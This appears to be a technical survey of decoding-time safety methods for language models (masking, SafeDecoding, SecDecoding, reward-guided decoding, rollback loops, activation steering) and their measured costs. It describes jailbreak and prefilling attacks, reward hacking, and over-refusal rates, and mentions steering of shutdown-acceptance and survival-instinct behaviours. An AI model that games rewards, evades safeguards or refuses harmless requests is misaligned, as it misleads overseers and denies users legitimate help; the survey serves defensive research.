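Masking doesn't lower either path's chance of producing a valid answer, as the proof requires. It makes a valid answer ten times as likely through A but only slightly more likely through B. If A leads to a wrong answer and B to the right one, masking raises accuracy from 36% to 40%, while resampling would raise it to 86%.

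Masking also changes the kind of error, which accuracy doesn't measure. Most failures without the mask are invalid outputs, which software can detect and reject. Once the mask is applied, every failure is a wrong answer in the correct format, which is harder to notice. A developer who has the time and compute to retry may therefore get worse results with the mask, even though the proof is correct.

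### Correcting the odds

In *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this distortion in a real model. They asked Mixtral-8x7B for a string of zeros and ones that ends in 1, which it produced about 90% of the time. They then applied a grammar that allowed only 00000 and any five-digit string of zeros and ones starting with 1. With masking, only 30% of the strings ended in 1, because the model often started with 0 and the mask then forced it to write four more zeros.

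Their proposed remedy, grammar-aligned decoding, aims to produce each valid output with the same relative probability as the original model. The exact rule for the next token is:

new probability of a token ∝ P(token) × c(token)

Here P(token) is the token's original probability, c is the chance that the model would produce a valid output if it continued from that token without a mask, and ∝ means that the results are rescaled to sum to one. In the two-path example, c is 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B, which gives the same 14% and 86% as resampling. Ordinary masking in effect treats c as 1 whenever a valid ending exists, even a very unlikely one.

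Calculating c exactly requires adding up the probabilities of every possible continuation, which is rarely feasible. Park and colleagues estimate it with a method called ASAp, which starts out as ordinary masking. After each sample, ASAp records how much probability the forbidden tokens held and lowers its estimates of c accordingly. Park and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the exact values as the number of samples grows. In tests on program-writing and language tasks, ASAp often produced outputs that were more likely under the original model than those from ordinary masking.

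But ASAp is slow, and *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) reports that it can need thousands of samples before it begins to converge. Özgü, Wu and colleagues present a faster method in *The Parser Already Knows* (2026). They take 1,000 unmasked outputs for each grammar, check which are valid, and train a small model to estimate c from the candidate token and the parser's current position in the grammar. During generation, the method adds the logarithm of this estimate to the token's logit.

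On grammars for database queries and a type of logical expression, the full version of the method came about four to five times closer to the target distribution than masking did, as measured by KL divergence (a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another). Generation took at most 1.25 times as long as with masking, whereas ASAp took up to 20 times as long. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the model with the grammar in place, which changes its weights.

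Matching the original model's probabilities does not guarantee better answers, because the model may assign a higher probability to a wrong answer. The correction may also have little loss to recover. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, masking accounted for only 1.6 points of the average loss, so even a perfect correction would have left most of it. The correction should matter more where a rule often leads the model to begin outputs that have few good endings.

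Safety rules may be of this kind. The classifier in Einbinder and colleagues' value-filtered decoding estimates a quantity much like c, but for safe outputs rather than valid ones. In the two-path example, a threshold of 0.5 would remove path A. A threshold of 0.05 would keep both paths, and A would remain the more likely one, at 60%.

### Limiting what an agent may do

This evidence should be applied to safety rules with caution, because they are meant to change an answer's content when it is harmful, whereas format rules are meant to leave the content alone. Lee and colleagues also warn against applying their results to function calling, where a constraint can determine whether an action is correct, not just its format.

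An AI agent acts through function calls, or tool calls, in which the model writes the name of a tool and the details it needs, and software carries out the action. *MENTOR* (2026) uses masking to stop an agent from making unsafe calls. The system tracks what the agent has done and determines which calls would be unsafe next. If `book_flight` is unsafe but `book_train` is not, the mask allows the shared beginning "book_" and then blocks "flight". The system also blocks tokens that would complete an unsafe detail and raises the probability of calls that would advance the task. It does not alter text outside tool calls, so the model can still reason freely before it acts.

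*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a system that generates candidate calls until one complies with the policy. If none does within a set number of attempts, the system issues a call that reports an error, so the agent still has an option when no permitted action fits.

Such a way out matters because the next most likely action may not be a good one. Suppose a customer asks an agent to delete an account, and the policy forbids deletion until the agent has checked the customer's identity. The model gives `delete_account` a probability of 90%, `suspend_account` 8% and `ask_for_identification` 2%. Masking deletion raises suspension to 80% and the identity check to 20%. The right action is allowed and is now ten times as likely, as the proof shows, but the agent will probably suspend an account that the customer wanted to delete.

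In other cases the rule would exclude the right action. The customer may already have proved their identity in a way that the tracking software missed. An approved list of email recipients may leave out the one person who needs the message. A grammar may require a tool call when the agent should reply with a question or do nothing. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) tries to fit the restrictions to the job by giving each task its own policy. (It applies them to diffusion models, which refine a whole output in several steps instead of writing it one token at a time.) Even so, a policy fixed at the start could block an action that becomes necessary halfway through. A rule against insecure code can fail in the same way if it blocks a function that has safe uses.

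Software can also check a call after the model proposes it, which is filtering and not a decoding-time intervention. *LEANGUARD* (2026) compares each proposed call with a formal policy and can return a message that identifies any broken rule and suggests a correction. On a benchmark for tool-using agents, five Qwen models of 0.8 to 27 billion parameters each made at least 33 forbidden calls without the guard and none with it. Their task success did not change significantly when the guard gave feedback, and four of the five did better with feedback than with a bare refusal. In the account example, such a message could prompt the agent to ask for identification, whereas a mask alone would give it no reason to reconsider.

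## What does re-weighting or searching over tokens cost?

Re-weighting doesn't rule out any token, but unlike masking, it can make a permitted token less likely. A bias towards one token takes probability from all the others, including the right one. The measured loss in performance ranges from a fraction of a point on GSM8K to more than a third of a model's score, and re-weighting can also cause extra refusals and slow down generation. Its effect on code is largely unknown. Of the four studies that introduced SafeDecoding, Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding, SecDecoding and SafeInfer, two tested mathematics and none gave a separate score for code.

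### Why confidence protects the right token

Suppose the right token has only one rival, and an operator adds a bias of 2 to the rival's logit. Softmax takes exponentials, so the bias multiplies the rival's odds by e², or about 7.4. For a right token with probability *p* and a bias of *b* on its rival:

new probability of the right token = *p* ÷ (*p* + (1 − *p*) × e^*b*)

The bias lowers a correct token's probability from 0.50 to about 0.12, but from 0.99 to only about 0.93. If the software always picks the most likely token, the bias changes the choice only when the correct token's probability started below about 0.88.

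The damage therefore occurs at steps where the model's probability was already spread over several tokens. A model that is copying a number from the question usually gives one token nearly all the probability. It may split the probability much more evenly between multiplying and dividing, and a bias can then change which one it picks.

The favoured token also has to be a plausible rival. In the middle of a calculation, "Sorry" might have a probability of 0.0001, which a bias of 2 raises to only 0.0007. At the start of an answer about killing a Linux process, it might have 0.05, which becomes 0.28. A bias towards refusal words is thus more likely to cause over-refusal than bad arithmetic. (Watermarking, which adds a bias to a changing set of ordinary tokens so that software can later recognise the text, lacks this protection.)

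### SafeDecoding, step by step

A fixed bias on "Sorry" makes refusals more likely whatever the question. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *SafeDecoding*, proposed an adjustment that depends on the question. Their target was jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. They noticed that even when a jailbreak makes "Sure" the most likely first word, words that open a refusal are still among the top candidates. SafeDecoding tries to lift those words above "Sure" in four steps:

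1. Developers make an "expert", a copy of the model with extra safety training. The model answers 36 harmful questions, twice each, and GPT-4 picks out the clear refusals. Training the copy on these takes less than a minute.
2. During generation, both models rank the possible next tokens. The software goes down the two rankings until they have at least five tokens in common, and considers only those.
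3. It gives each shared token a new value and rescales the values to sum to one:

   new value = original probability + *α* × (expert's probability − original probability)

4. It does this for the first two tokens only. The original model then writes the rest alone.

Xu and colleagues set *α* to 3. At 1, the formula would simply return the expert's probabilities, so at 3 it moves three times as far from the original model as the expert does. Suppose a jailbreak asks for bomb-making instructions and, to keep the sums short, that the two models share only three candidates:

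| Token | Original | Expert | New value | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 60% | 45% | 0.15 | 16% |
| "I" | 25% | 35% | 0.55 | 58% |
| "Sorry" | 10% | 15% | 0.25 | 26% |

For "I", the sum is 0.25 + 3 × (0.35 − 0.25) = 0.55. The expert alone would still have scored "Sure" higher, but the mixture scores "I" higher, which probably leads to "I cannot".

The same amplification can make the model refuse a harmless question. Suppose that for the Linux question the original model gives "To" 50%, "You" 40% and "I" 5%, while the expert, which was further trained only on refusals, gives them 40%, 30% and 25%. The expert would probably answer. But amplification changes the values to 0.20, 0.10 and 0.65, so "I" rises to 68% after normalization and the model may well refuse.

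### What SafeDecoding costs

Xu and colleagues tested five open models of about 7 billion parameters. On Vicuna, which has weak safety training, one jailbreak method's success rate fell from 100% to 0% and another's from 88% to 4%. They measured the usefulness of two of the models with MT-Bench, which grades answers from 1 to 10, and Just-Eval, which grades qualities such as helpfulness and depth from 1 to 5. Vicuna's MT-Bench score fell from 6.70 to 6.63 and Llama 2's from 6.38 to 6.07. Vicuna's helpfulness score on Just-Eval fell from 4.25 to 4.07.

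The study gives only the overall MT-Bench score, which averages reasoning, mathematics and coding questions with writing and role-play, so a serious loss in mathematics could go unnoticed.

The expert working alone scored only 3.46 on MT-Bench, partly because it refused harmless requests. Returning control to the original model after two tokens avoids most of that loss, but the original model can then comply after an initial refusal, as it did in 31 of 250 responses to harmful questions.

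Two later studies used SafeDecoding as a comparison and also tested mathematics. In *SAFEINFER*, Banerjee, Layek and colleagues found almost no loss on GSM8K, where Llama 2's score fell from 22.3% to 22.0%. (This study is separate from CRANE, whose first author is also called Banerjee.) In *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025) also found small losses in two Llama 2 models, but Vicuna's score fell from 24.6 to 15.5.

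Changing a few opening tokens lowered Vicuna's score by over a third, possibly because the model refused some of the problems or because the different opening led it to answer without working through the steps. The study does not separate refusals from mistakes, so we can't tell from the score which explanation is right.

The two studies also measured over-refusal with XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous. Their figures for SafeDecoding on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 are far apart:

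| Study and scoring method | No defence | SafeDecoding |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, language model as judge | 20.0% | 28.4% |
| Wang and colleagues, search for refusal phrases | 26.8% | 65.6% |
| Banerjee and colleagues, sorting into full and partial refusals | 17.8% | 80.3% |

Wang and colleagues used both scoring methods in the same test, so the 37-point gap comes from the scoring alone. SafeDecoding makes the model more likely to open with an apology, and some answers may have begun with "I cannot" and then helped anyway. A phrase search counts these as refusals, but a judge that reads the whole answer may not. Even by the most lenient count, over-refusal rose by 8 points, a much clearer drawback than the small change on MT-Bench.

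### A small model as the expert

SafeDecoding needs a safety-trained copy of every model it protects, which is expensive for a large model. It also does little once a harmful answer has begun. In a "prefilling" attack, the attacker writes the first words of the answer and the model continues from there. When Wang and colleagues prefilled 20 tokens of the answer for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the attack worked 32% of the time without a defence and 31% with SafeDecoding.

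Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding addresses both problems with a single small expert, a 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama model that the researchers trained to stop even after a harmful beginning. The expert stays active throughout the answer, so TinyLlama's very poor mathematics becomes a problem. When the researchers simply substituted it for SafeDecoding's expert, giving it a large weight badly damaged GSM8K scores, and giving it a small weight provided too little protection.

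They therefore switch between two kinds of mixture, depending on how well the models agree. The small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, a technique known as speculative sampling. The software records how many drafts survive in each short block of text:

- If most survive, it assumes that the question is harmless. It uses a low *α* of 0.3 for the Llama models and considers only candidates that both models rank highly. If this would exclude all of the large model's top few choices, it uses the large model's own list of candidates.
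- If few survive, it suspects an attack. It raises *α* to 0.8 and considers the top candidates of either model, so that a refusal can win even if the large model ranks it low.

With this method, the prefilling attack on the 13-billion-parameter model worked 5% of the time. Over-refusal on XSTest rose by less than a point in the smaller Llama 2, according to the judge. The effect on GSM8K was less even:

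| GSM8K score | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Vicuna 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 15.9 | 32.3 | 24.6 |
| SafeDecoding | 14.6 | 31.5 | 15.5 |
| Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding | 13.7 | 26.5 | 22.4 |
| Safety training of the large model | 11.6 | not reported | 11.0 |

Adding the small expert lowered the 13-billion-parameter model's score by 5.8 points, almost a fifth, even though mathematics problems should have triggered the gentler mixture. An *α* of 0.3 still gives the small model 30% of the weight. Suppose the large model assigns a probability of 55% to the right digit and 35% to a wrong one, while the small model assigns them 10% and 80%. The mixture then gives the right digit 41.5% and the wrong one 48.5%. If the large model had assigned 95% to the right digit, the mixture would have favored that digit whatever the small model predicted.

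Extra safety training of the large model aims at the same kind of protection as the decoding method, but it hurt performance more in both models where the researchers tried it. The two approaches achieved roughly similar safety on Llama, and the decoding method was safer on Vicuna.

These scores warrant some caution because Wang and colleagues scored GSM8K with ROUGE-1, which measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer. Most studies instead check whether the final number is right. Wang and colleagues also tested general helpfulness with Just-Eval, but they did not test code.

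### Adding only the difference between two small models

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SecDecoding*, a different group, found another way to keep a small model's weaknesses out of the answer. They use two small models, one ordinary and one with safety training, and pass on only the difference between them:

new logit = large model's logit + *α* × (safe small model's logit − ordinary small model's logit)

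This is the DExperts formula with a variable strength. If both small models make the same arithmetic mistake, it cancels out. The remaining difference should mostly be the effect of the safety training.

The strength depends on how much the small models disagree about a list of "safety tokens" and on how far the answer has progressed:

*α* = 10 × (1 − e^(−10*d*)) × e^(−0.05(*t* − 1))

Here *d* is the total difference between the probabilities that the two models give to the listed tokens, and *t* is the token's position in the answer. At the first token, *α* is about 9.9 when *d* is 0.5, a large difference, and about 0.95 when *d* is 0.01. By the hundredth token, *α* cannot exceed 0.07, whatever the value of *d*. The method therefore barely interferes with most of a long solution, but it also barely interferes with harmful content that first appears late in an answer.

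The trigger is less specific to safety than its name suggests, because the list of safety tokens includes "can", "with", "help" and the comma as well as "Sorry" and "illegal". Two small models could differ on these common tokens in an answer that has nothing to do with safety.

SecDecoding reduced the average success rate of seven jailbreak methods from 68% to 1% on Qwen2-7B, and from 63% to 3% on a version of Llama3-8B whose safety training had been removed. MMLU scores barely changed, going from 64.0% to 64.3% for Qwen and from 64.3% to 63.6% for Llama. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions, Qwen lost less than a point, but the Llama model fell from 51.9% to 43.2%, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama fell from 66.2% to 54.4%. The two Llama losses are hard to reconcile with the researchers' conclusion that the method maintains helpfulness.

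These tests are also weak evidence about reasoning, because the software limited MMLU and TruthfulQA answers to one token, the letter of an option. Only Just-Eval had longer answers, and the study did not test mathematics or code.

The one-token format may also explain SafeDecoding's poor result in the same study. Wang and colleagues found that it cut Llama3-8B's MMLU score from 64.3% to 23.4%, slightly worse than guessing, but lowered Qwen2-7B's by only 1.4 points. They had not tuned its settings extensively, and they applied it to the first four tokens of each answer, which cover the whole answer when it is a single letter. An expert model that has learned to refuse almost everything could make the answer letters too unlikely to be chosen, even when the original model would have answered correctly.

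SafeInfer, from Banerjee and colleagues, had the smallest measured loss in mathematics. It adds a safety vector, then lowers the probability of tokens favoured by a copy of the model trained on harmful answers. GSM8K scores fell from 22.3% to 22.1% for Llama 2 and from 51.9% to 51.5% for Mistral, a drop of perhaps three to five questions out of about 1,300. MMLU fell by less than half a point in both. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the share of unsafe answers fell from 20% to 3% for Llama 2 and from 65% to 22% for Mistral.

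Re-weighting seems to account for most of the safety improvement in Llama 2. On the same requests, the vector alone reduced unsafe answers to 15%, while re-weighting alone reduced them to 2%. The researchers did not run the capability tests on the two parts separately, so it is unclear whether either part reduces capability while the other offsets the loss. They also did not test code.

### Guidance from a reward model

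Guided generation can use any score, including one for politeness or helpfulness, whereas the methods above get their signal from models that have learned to refuse. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares two well-known ways of scoring tokens, ARGS ("alignment as reward-guided search") and controlled decoding. Both use exponential re-weighting, which multiplies each token's probability by exp(score ÷ *β*) and rescales the results, so a smaller *β* gives the score more influence.

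The methods differ in where the score comes from. Like reward-augmented decoding, ARGS has a reward model grade each likely next token together with the text so far, as if the answer ended there. Controlled decoding uses a separate predictor, trained to estimate the final grade from an unfinished answer. To train it, developers collect complete answers from the language model and have the reward model grade them.

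ARGS is simpler to set up than controlled decoding, but reward models learn from complete answers and can misjudge unfinished ones. For example, "Use the kill" looks worse than "Use the kill command to stop the process". Controlled decoding tries to predict how the answer will turn out, but the prediction may be poor. In tests by Wang and colleagues, controlled decoding raised the average reward of Qwen3-8B but not of Llama3-8B.

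Either method can also exploit faults in the reward model, producing output that scores highly but is worse or incoherent. This is known as reward hacking. Suppose a model would give a correct Linux command 80% of the time and a vague answer full of warnings 20% of the time. A flawed reward model overrates warnings, giving the correct answer 1 point and the vague one 3. The share of correct answers falls to 60% with *β* at 2, 35% at 1 and 7% at 0.5, while the average reward rises at each step.

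One remedy is to limit the score. If the score must lie between 0 and *B*, guidance can change the odds between two answers by a factor of at most exp(*B* ÷ *β*). With *B* at 2 and *β* at 1, that factor is 7.4, the same as in the logit-bias example. But a cap can also erase useful differences between rewards. Cutting off rewards above a limit lowered Qwen3-8B's average reward under controlled decoding from 3.10 to 2.96. Wang and colleagues instead reshape the rewards around a threshold for each prompt, which raised the average to 3.37.

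These gains are not evidence that capability survived, because the reward model that guided the answers also scored them. Even a flawed system should score higher under that setup. To check for reward hacking, the researchers asked GPT-4 to compare answers, and it rated their method better than or tied with the other guided versions about two-thirds of the time. The comparison did not include the unguided model. The other measures were variety of wording and similarity between question and answer. A fluent, relevant solution with the wrong result could do well on all of these measures.

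### Detecting, rolling back and revising

Instead of adjusting every token, a system can wait until something goes wrong. *CARE* describes a loop of this kind:

1. The model writes as usual, but the software keeps the latest 40 tokens hidden from the user.
2. After every 20 tokens, a guard model checks the whole answer so far.
3. If the guard flags it, the software deletes the hidden tokens and returns the model to its earlier state.
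4. The model writes a replacement under some intervention. The loop repeats until the guard approves or the system reaches a limit, which was five attempts in the main tests.

The intervention in step 4 can be re-weighting or what the researchers call introspection. In introspection, the model receives its own answer and an instruction to criticise it, starting with "...oh I'm sorry, I just realized". The criticism becomes part of the answer and steers what follows.

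The tests used Qwen2.5-7B on BeaverTails, a safety benchmark. A classifier counted harmful answers, and GPT-4o judged how often the model's answers beat its own:

| Method | Harmful answers | Wins against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive decoding, always on | 6.6% | close to 0% |
| Contrastive decoding, within the loop | 4.6% | 49.6% |
| ARGS, always on | 11.6% | 53.1% |
| ARGS, within the loop | 6.6% | 56.2% |
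| Introspection, within the loop | 4.5% | 56.0% |
| Rewriting with no special intervention | 10.1% | 58.3% |

These results come from the strongest contrastive decoding and ARGS settings tested. Without any intervention, 12.3% of answers were harmful, so always-on ARGS improved safety only slightly. Always-on contrastive decoding made the answers unusable.

The formula for contrastive decoding may explain the collapse in CARE's test. From the model's logits, it subtracts *α* times those of an uncensored version that is also prompted to be unsafe. On a harmless question the two models should largely agree, and if their logits were identical, the subtraction would multiply each logit by 1 − *α*. At an *α* of 0.5, a token that had been 7.4 times as likely as another would be only 2.7 times as likely. At an *α* of 1, every token in the vocabulary would be equally likely. SecDecoding avoids this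 by keeping the large model's logits at full strength and adding a difference that shrinks when the small models agree. CARE's result is therefore a warning about using one formula at high strength, and other forms of re-weighting need not cause the same collapse.

The loop limits any loss of quality to stretches that the guard has flagged. There is still some loss, since introspection won slightly less often than plain rewriting. A longer hidden stretch made answers safer, but it also increased the wait and gradually lowered quality. With a long enough stretch, the share of harmful answers fell to about 1%. When the stretch was kept at 20 tokens, allowing more attempts stopped reducing that share at around 4.5%.

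More attempts also make it more likely that a harmful passage will get past the guard. If a guard misses 5% of harmful passages and a model writes five harmful replacements, the chance that at least one gets through is about 23%, assuming the misses are independent. This is a form of reward hacking too, although nobody trained the model to do it. A classifier also produced the figures for harmful answers, so some of the apparent improvement may come from harmful passages that classifiers tend to miss.

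Winning against GPT-4o on safety-related questions is a broad measure of quality, but it does not show whether a rollback in the middle of a proof or program would leave the rest consistent.

### Time is also a cost

An intervention that leaves accuracy unchanged may still make each answer slower or require more computation. In tests by Xu and colleagues, SafeDecoding took only 1.03 to 1.07 times as long per token as generation without it, because its second model runs only at the start. ARGS probably slows generation much more. With ten candidates per token, a 128-token answer needs 1,280 reward scores, and the reward models tested by Wang and colleagues were about as large as the models they guided. Their study reports an average of 14.05 seconds per prompt but gives no time for the unguided model, so the slowdown can't be calculated.

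Two of the other methods appear to save time. Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding took 0.71 times as long per token as the undefended Llama 2 13B, and SecDecoding made a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model 1.51 times as fast. Both savings come from speculative sampling, which an undefended model could also use, so a fair speed test would use it for both the defended and undefended models. Without speculative sampling, SecDecoding slowed the Qwen model from 3.7 tokens per second to 2.5, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama from 7.2 to 2.3. Those figures are a better guide to how much the safety step itself slows generation.

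In CARE, the user waits for the first 40 tokens before seeing anything and for another 40 whenever the system rewrites a passage. With introspection, the average wait on BeaverTails was 57 tokens, which implies about 0.4 rewrites per answer. At 50 tokens per second, a 57-token wait lasts just over a second. Ordinary questions should trigger fewer rewrites, but the initial delay remains. The token count excludes the time the guard takes to run its checks, and a 1,000-token answer needs about 50 of them.

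Monitoring alone can add much less overhead. Ant Group's *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes a small classifier that runs on activations the model has already computed, so no second model has to process the text again. It scores every token for harmful intent, unsafe content and likely factual errors. The developers adapted it to 29 open models and measured less than 0.5% extra serving time, or at most 0.15 seconds on a 30-second answer. These figures exclude any rewriting that the scores trigger, which takes additional time.

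Evaluations should also compare the methods that need more computation with other uses of the same computation. Instead of scoring ten candidates for every token, a developer could have the model write ten complete answers, score each one once and return the best. This takes roughly the same computation if the reward model and the main model are of similar size. Choosing among finished answers can still exploit a flawed reward model, but it leaves each answer's reasoning as the model wrote it, and the reward model scores complete answers of the kind it was trained on.

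For mathematics, the developer could skip the reward model and take a majority vote over several ordinary attempts. If a model solves a problem 60% of the time and its attempts are independent, the majority of eleven attempts would be right about 75% of the time. Real attempts tend to repeat the same mistakes, so the gain would usually be smaller. Even so, a guided model that matches the accuracy of one ordinary attempt may use enough computation for the unguided model to beat that accuracy by voting. None of the capability tests of these methods included a majority-vote baseline.

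## What does steering a model's activations cost?

Steering a model at every token can cause no measurable loss of mathematical ability or remove nearly all of it, and a small change in steering strength can make the difference. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues, 2024) reports the most direct test on a safety behaviour. Steering raised a small model's refusal rate on harmful requests from 58% to 91%, and its GSM8K accuracy fell from 82.5% to 70.0%. Research on other behaviours has also found losses in mathematics, although one study reported that scores on knowledge tests barely changed.

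### Building a steering vector

Researchers often build a steering vector from pairs of examples that differ in one behaviour. For refusal, each pair might contain the same request with an answer that declines and an answer that complies. The software runs the model on both versions and records the residual stream at one layer, at the token where the answer appears. It then subtracts one recording from the other and averages the differences over all *N* pairs:

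*v* = (1 ÷ *N*) × Σ (*h*⁺ − *h*⁻)

Here *h*⁺ is the recording for the answer that shows the behaviour, and *h*⁻ is the recording for the answer that doesn't. Researchers call this method contrastive activation addition.

Averaging removes differences that come from chance. Suppose the residual stream held only two numbers (in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model it holds 4,096). If one pair gives a difference of (2, −1) and another gives (2, 1), the average is (2, 0) because the differences in the second number cancel. But anything that regularly accompanies refusal in the examples, such as an apologetic tone, stays in the vector.

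During generation, the software multiplies this vector by the steering strength *α* and adds the result to the residual stream at each new token. For example, if *v* is (2, 0) and *α* is 1.5, a residual stream of (5, 7) becomes (8, 7). A negative *α* pushes the model away from the behaviour. The software makes the same addition whether the user asks how to build a bomb or how to kill a Linux process, so any loss in performance also affects answers to harmless questions.

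How well steering works also depends on the layer. Raj, who used 204 to 900 pairs per behaviour, found that steering worked best between a third and a half of the way through two Llama models and a Mistral model, but about two-thirds of the way through Qwen2.5-7B.

### Clamping a feature

O'Brien and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder instead of contrasting pairs. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that converts the residual stream into a much longer list of numbers, called features, then rebuilds the residual stream from that list. Training forces nearly all the features to be zero at each token, in the hope that each feature will correspond to a recognisable idea. Their autoencoder took its input from the sixth layer of Phi-3 Mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter Microsoft model. It had 24,576 features, only 32 of which could be active at a time.

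To steer with a feature, the software "clamps" it, which means replacing its value with a constant *c* and leaving the other features alone. The autoencoder rebuilds the residual stream from the edited list, and the software adds back whatever part of the original the autoencoder had failed to reproduce. Because the rebuilding step only multiplies and adds, the whole operation reduces to:

*x*′ = *x* + (*c* − *z*) × *d*

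Here *x* and *x*′ are the residual stream before and after steering, *z* is the value the feature would have at this token without clamping, and *d* is the direction in the residual stream that the feature controls. Clamping is therefore vector steering with a strength that changes from token to token. With a clamp of 12, a token where the feature is at 9 is pushed by 3, and a token where it is at 0 is pushed by 12. A refusal feature should normally be near zero when the question is harmless, so harmless questions tend to get the largest push.

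Steering still requires finding the right feature. O'Brien and colleagues asked Phi-3 Mini for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail and listed the 52 features that were active on at least two tokens of its refusal. They clamped each feature to 12 on a sample of 250 prompts and chose feature 22373, which raised refusals of harmful prompts the most.

### What refusal steering did to Phi-3 Mini

For the main tests, the researchers clamped this feature to 10, which they considered a good balance, and to 12, to prioritize safety. They also tried a system prompt that told the model to be responsible and to refuse users who kept pushing.

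| Phi-3 Mini | No steering | System prompt | Clamp at 10 | Clamp at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts refused (WildGuard test set) | 58.3% | 69.5% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Harmless prompts refused (WildGuard test set) | 6.0% | 18.1% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| Harmless prompts refused (XSTest) | 21.6% | 55.2% | 36.4% | 45.6% |
| MMLU | 68.8% | 68.0% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 65.0% | 67.2% | 60.1% | 53.8% |
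| GSM8K | 82.5% | 83.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

Over-refusal rose sharply, as one might expect from a feature that promotes refusal. The losses on the other benchmarks are more surprising. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the benchmark answers, so the model was giving wrong answers to questions it had previously got right. Accuracy fell in every broad subject area of MMLU. The steered model also picked option C far more often than any other, which suggests that it had partly stopped distinguishing between the options.

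The autoencoder itself did not cause the drop in performance. When the researchers replaced the residual stream with the autoencoder's reconstruction and clamped no features, Phi-3 Mini scored 85.7% on GSM8K and 66.5% on MMLU.

Weaker clamps reduce accuracy much less, but how well they block jailbreaks depends on the attack. One type of jailbreak adds a computer-generated string of characters to the request. Clamping two refusal features to 4 cut the success rate of these attacks from 54% to 13%, while MMLU accuracy fell by 3 points and GSM8K accuracy rose slightly. Another type uses a second language model to keep rewriting the request until it works. With feature 22373 clamped to 4, these attacks still succeeded 87% of the time. A clamp of 12 cut the rate to 10%, but at that setting the model lost more than half of its GSM8K accuracy.

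### A sudden drop in Llama

O'Brien and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B with a new autoencoder. The numbers on the clamp scale are not comparable between the two models, but the smaller steps in this test show how the cost grows:

| Llama 3.1 8B, feature 28305 | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 59.8% | 3.1% | 68.0% | 78.9% |
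| Clamp at 1.0 | 67.5% | 5.4% | 66.8% | 83.9% |
| Clamp at 1.5 | 72.8% | 6.9% | 65.6% | 81.4% |
| Clamp at 2.0 | 76.5% | 8.5% | 63.4% | 76.6% |
| Clamp at 2.5 | 80.0% | 11.9% | 59.1% | 60.7% |
| Clamp at 3.0 | 82.2% | 16.2% | 53.1% | 7.1% |

Raising the steering strength to 1.5 increased the model's refusal rate on harmful prompts by 13 points with no loss in mathematics. Raising it from 2.5 to 3.0 increased the refusal rate by only 2 points and reduced GSM8K accuracy by 54 points.

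MMLU scores decline steadily as steering gets stronger, while GSM8K scores hold up at first and then drop sharply. This may be because most tokens in a written solution are much more probable than the alternatives, so weak steering changes few of them. Once steering is strong enough to change some, the errors can build on one another. A score as low as 7% may also partly reflect answers that were incoherent or that the scoring software could not read.

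The choice of feature can matter as much as the strength. Clamping a second refusal feature in Llama, number 22992, at 2.5 made the model refuse 76.5% of harmful prompts, the same share as clamping feature 28305 at 2.0. At these settings, the model scored 76.6% on GSM8K with feature 28305 but 38.9% with feature 22992. Over-refusal on the WildGuard prompts was almost the same, and the MMLU scores were only 1.4 points apart, so a developer who checked only refusals and MMLU would have had little reason to prefer either feature.

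### Is the loss specific to safety features?

If reasoning and refusal share mechanisms inside the model, steering towards refusal might damage reasoning when steering towards other things would not. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues clamped feature 216 in Phi-3 Mini, which made the model bring up Western philosophy whatever the question. Clamping this feature could lower benchmark scores even more than clamping the refusal feature did. In one answer, the model claimed that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The researchers concluded that the losses reflect the limits of feature steering in general rather than a trade-off between safety and capability.

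The experiment does show that a feature need not be about safety for steering to do damage. It does not show that refusal features carry no extra cost of their own. The philosophy feature came from the same list of 52 that were active during the Molotov cocktail refusal, and it was not neutral towards refusal. When the researchers clamped it to 12 during their search, refusals of harmless prompts rose from about 6% to 30%, and refusals of harmful prompts fell from about 58% to 34%. (Some of these may have been rambling answers that the classifier mistook for refusals.)

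One feature is also a small sample, and clamping two features to the same value doesn't guarantee that their effects are equally strong. A better control would use many features unrelated to refusal, adjust each to change its own target behaviour by a similar amount, and compare the range of losses with those from several refusal features.

### Setting a budget for losses

A developer could limit how much a steering vector may reduce a model's capability. Raj tested this approach on four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, steering each model in both directions on seven behaviours, which gave 56 combinations. The behaviours were refusal, sycophancy, hallucination, willingness to accept correction or shutdown, a survival instinct, a preference for immediate reward, and cooperation with other AI systems.

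For each combination, Raj first chose the layer at which steering worked best. He then looked for the strength that changed the behaviour most while keeping losses within a limit of 1, 3 or 5 points on three multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a text). The whole 95% confidence interval for each loss had to fall within the limit. Finally, he fixed the setting and tested it on new questions.

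Effects on behaviour carried over well. The chosen settings raised the probability of the intended answer by about 12 points on average, on both the old and the new questions. The capability limits were less reliable:

| Budget | Combinations with a usable setting | Still effective and within budget on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 of 24 |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 of 55 |
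| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 of 56 |

Some of the failures at 1 point may be measurement noise rather than real damage, since even 1,500 questions leave a margin of error of about that size.

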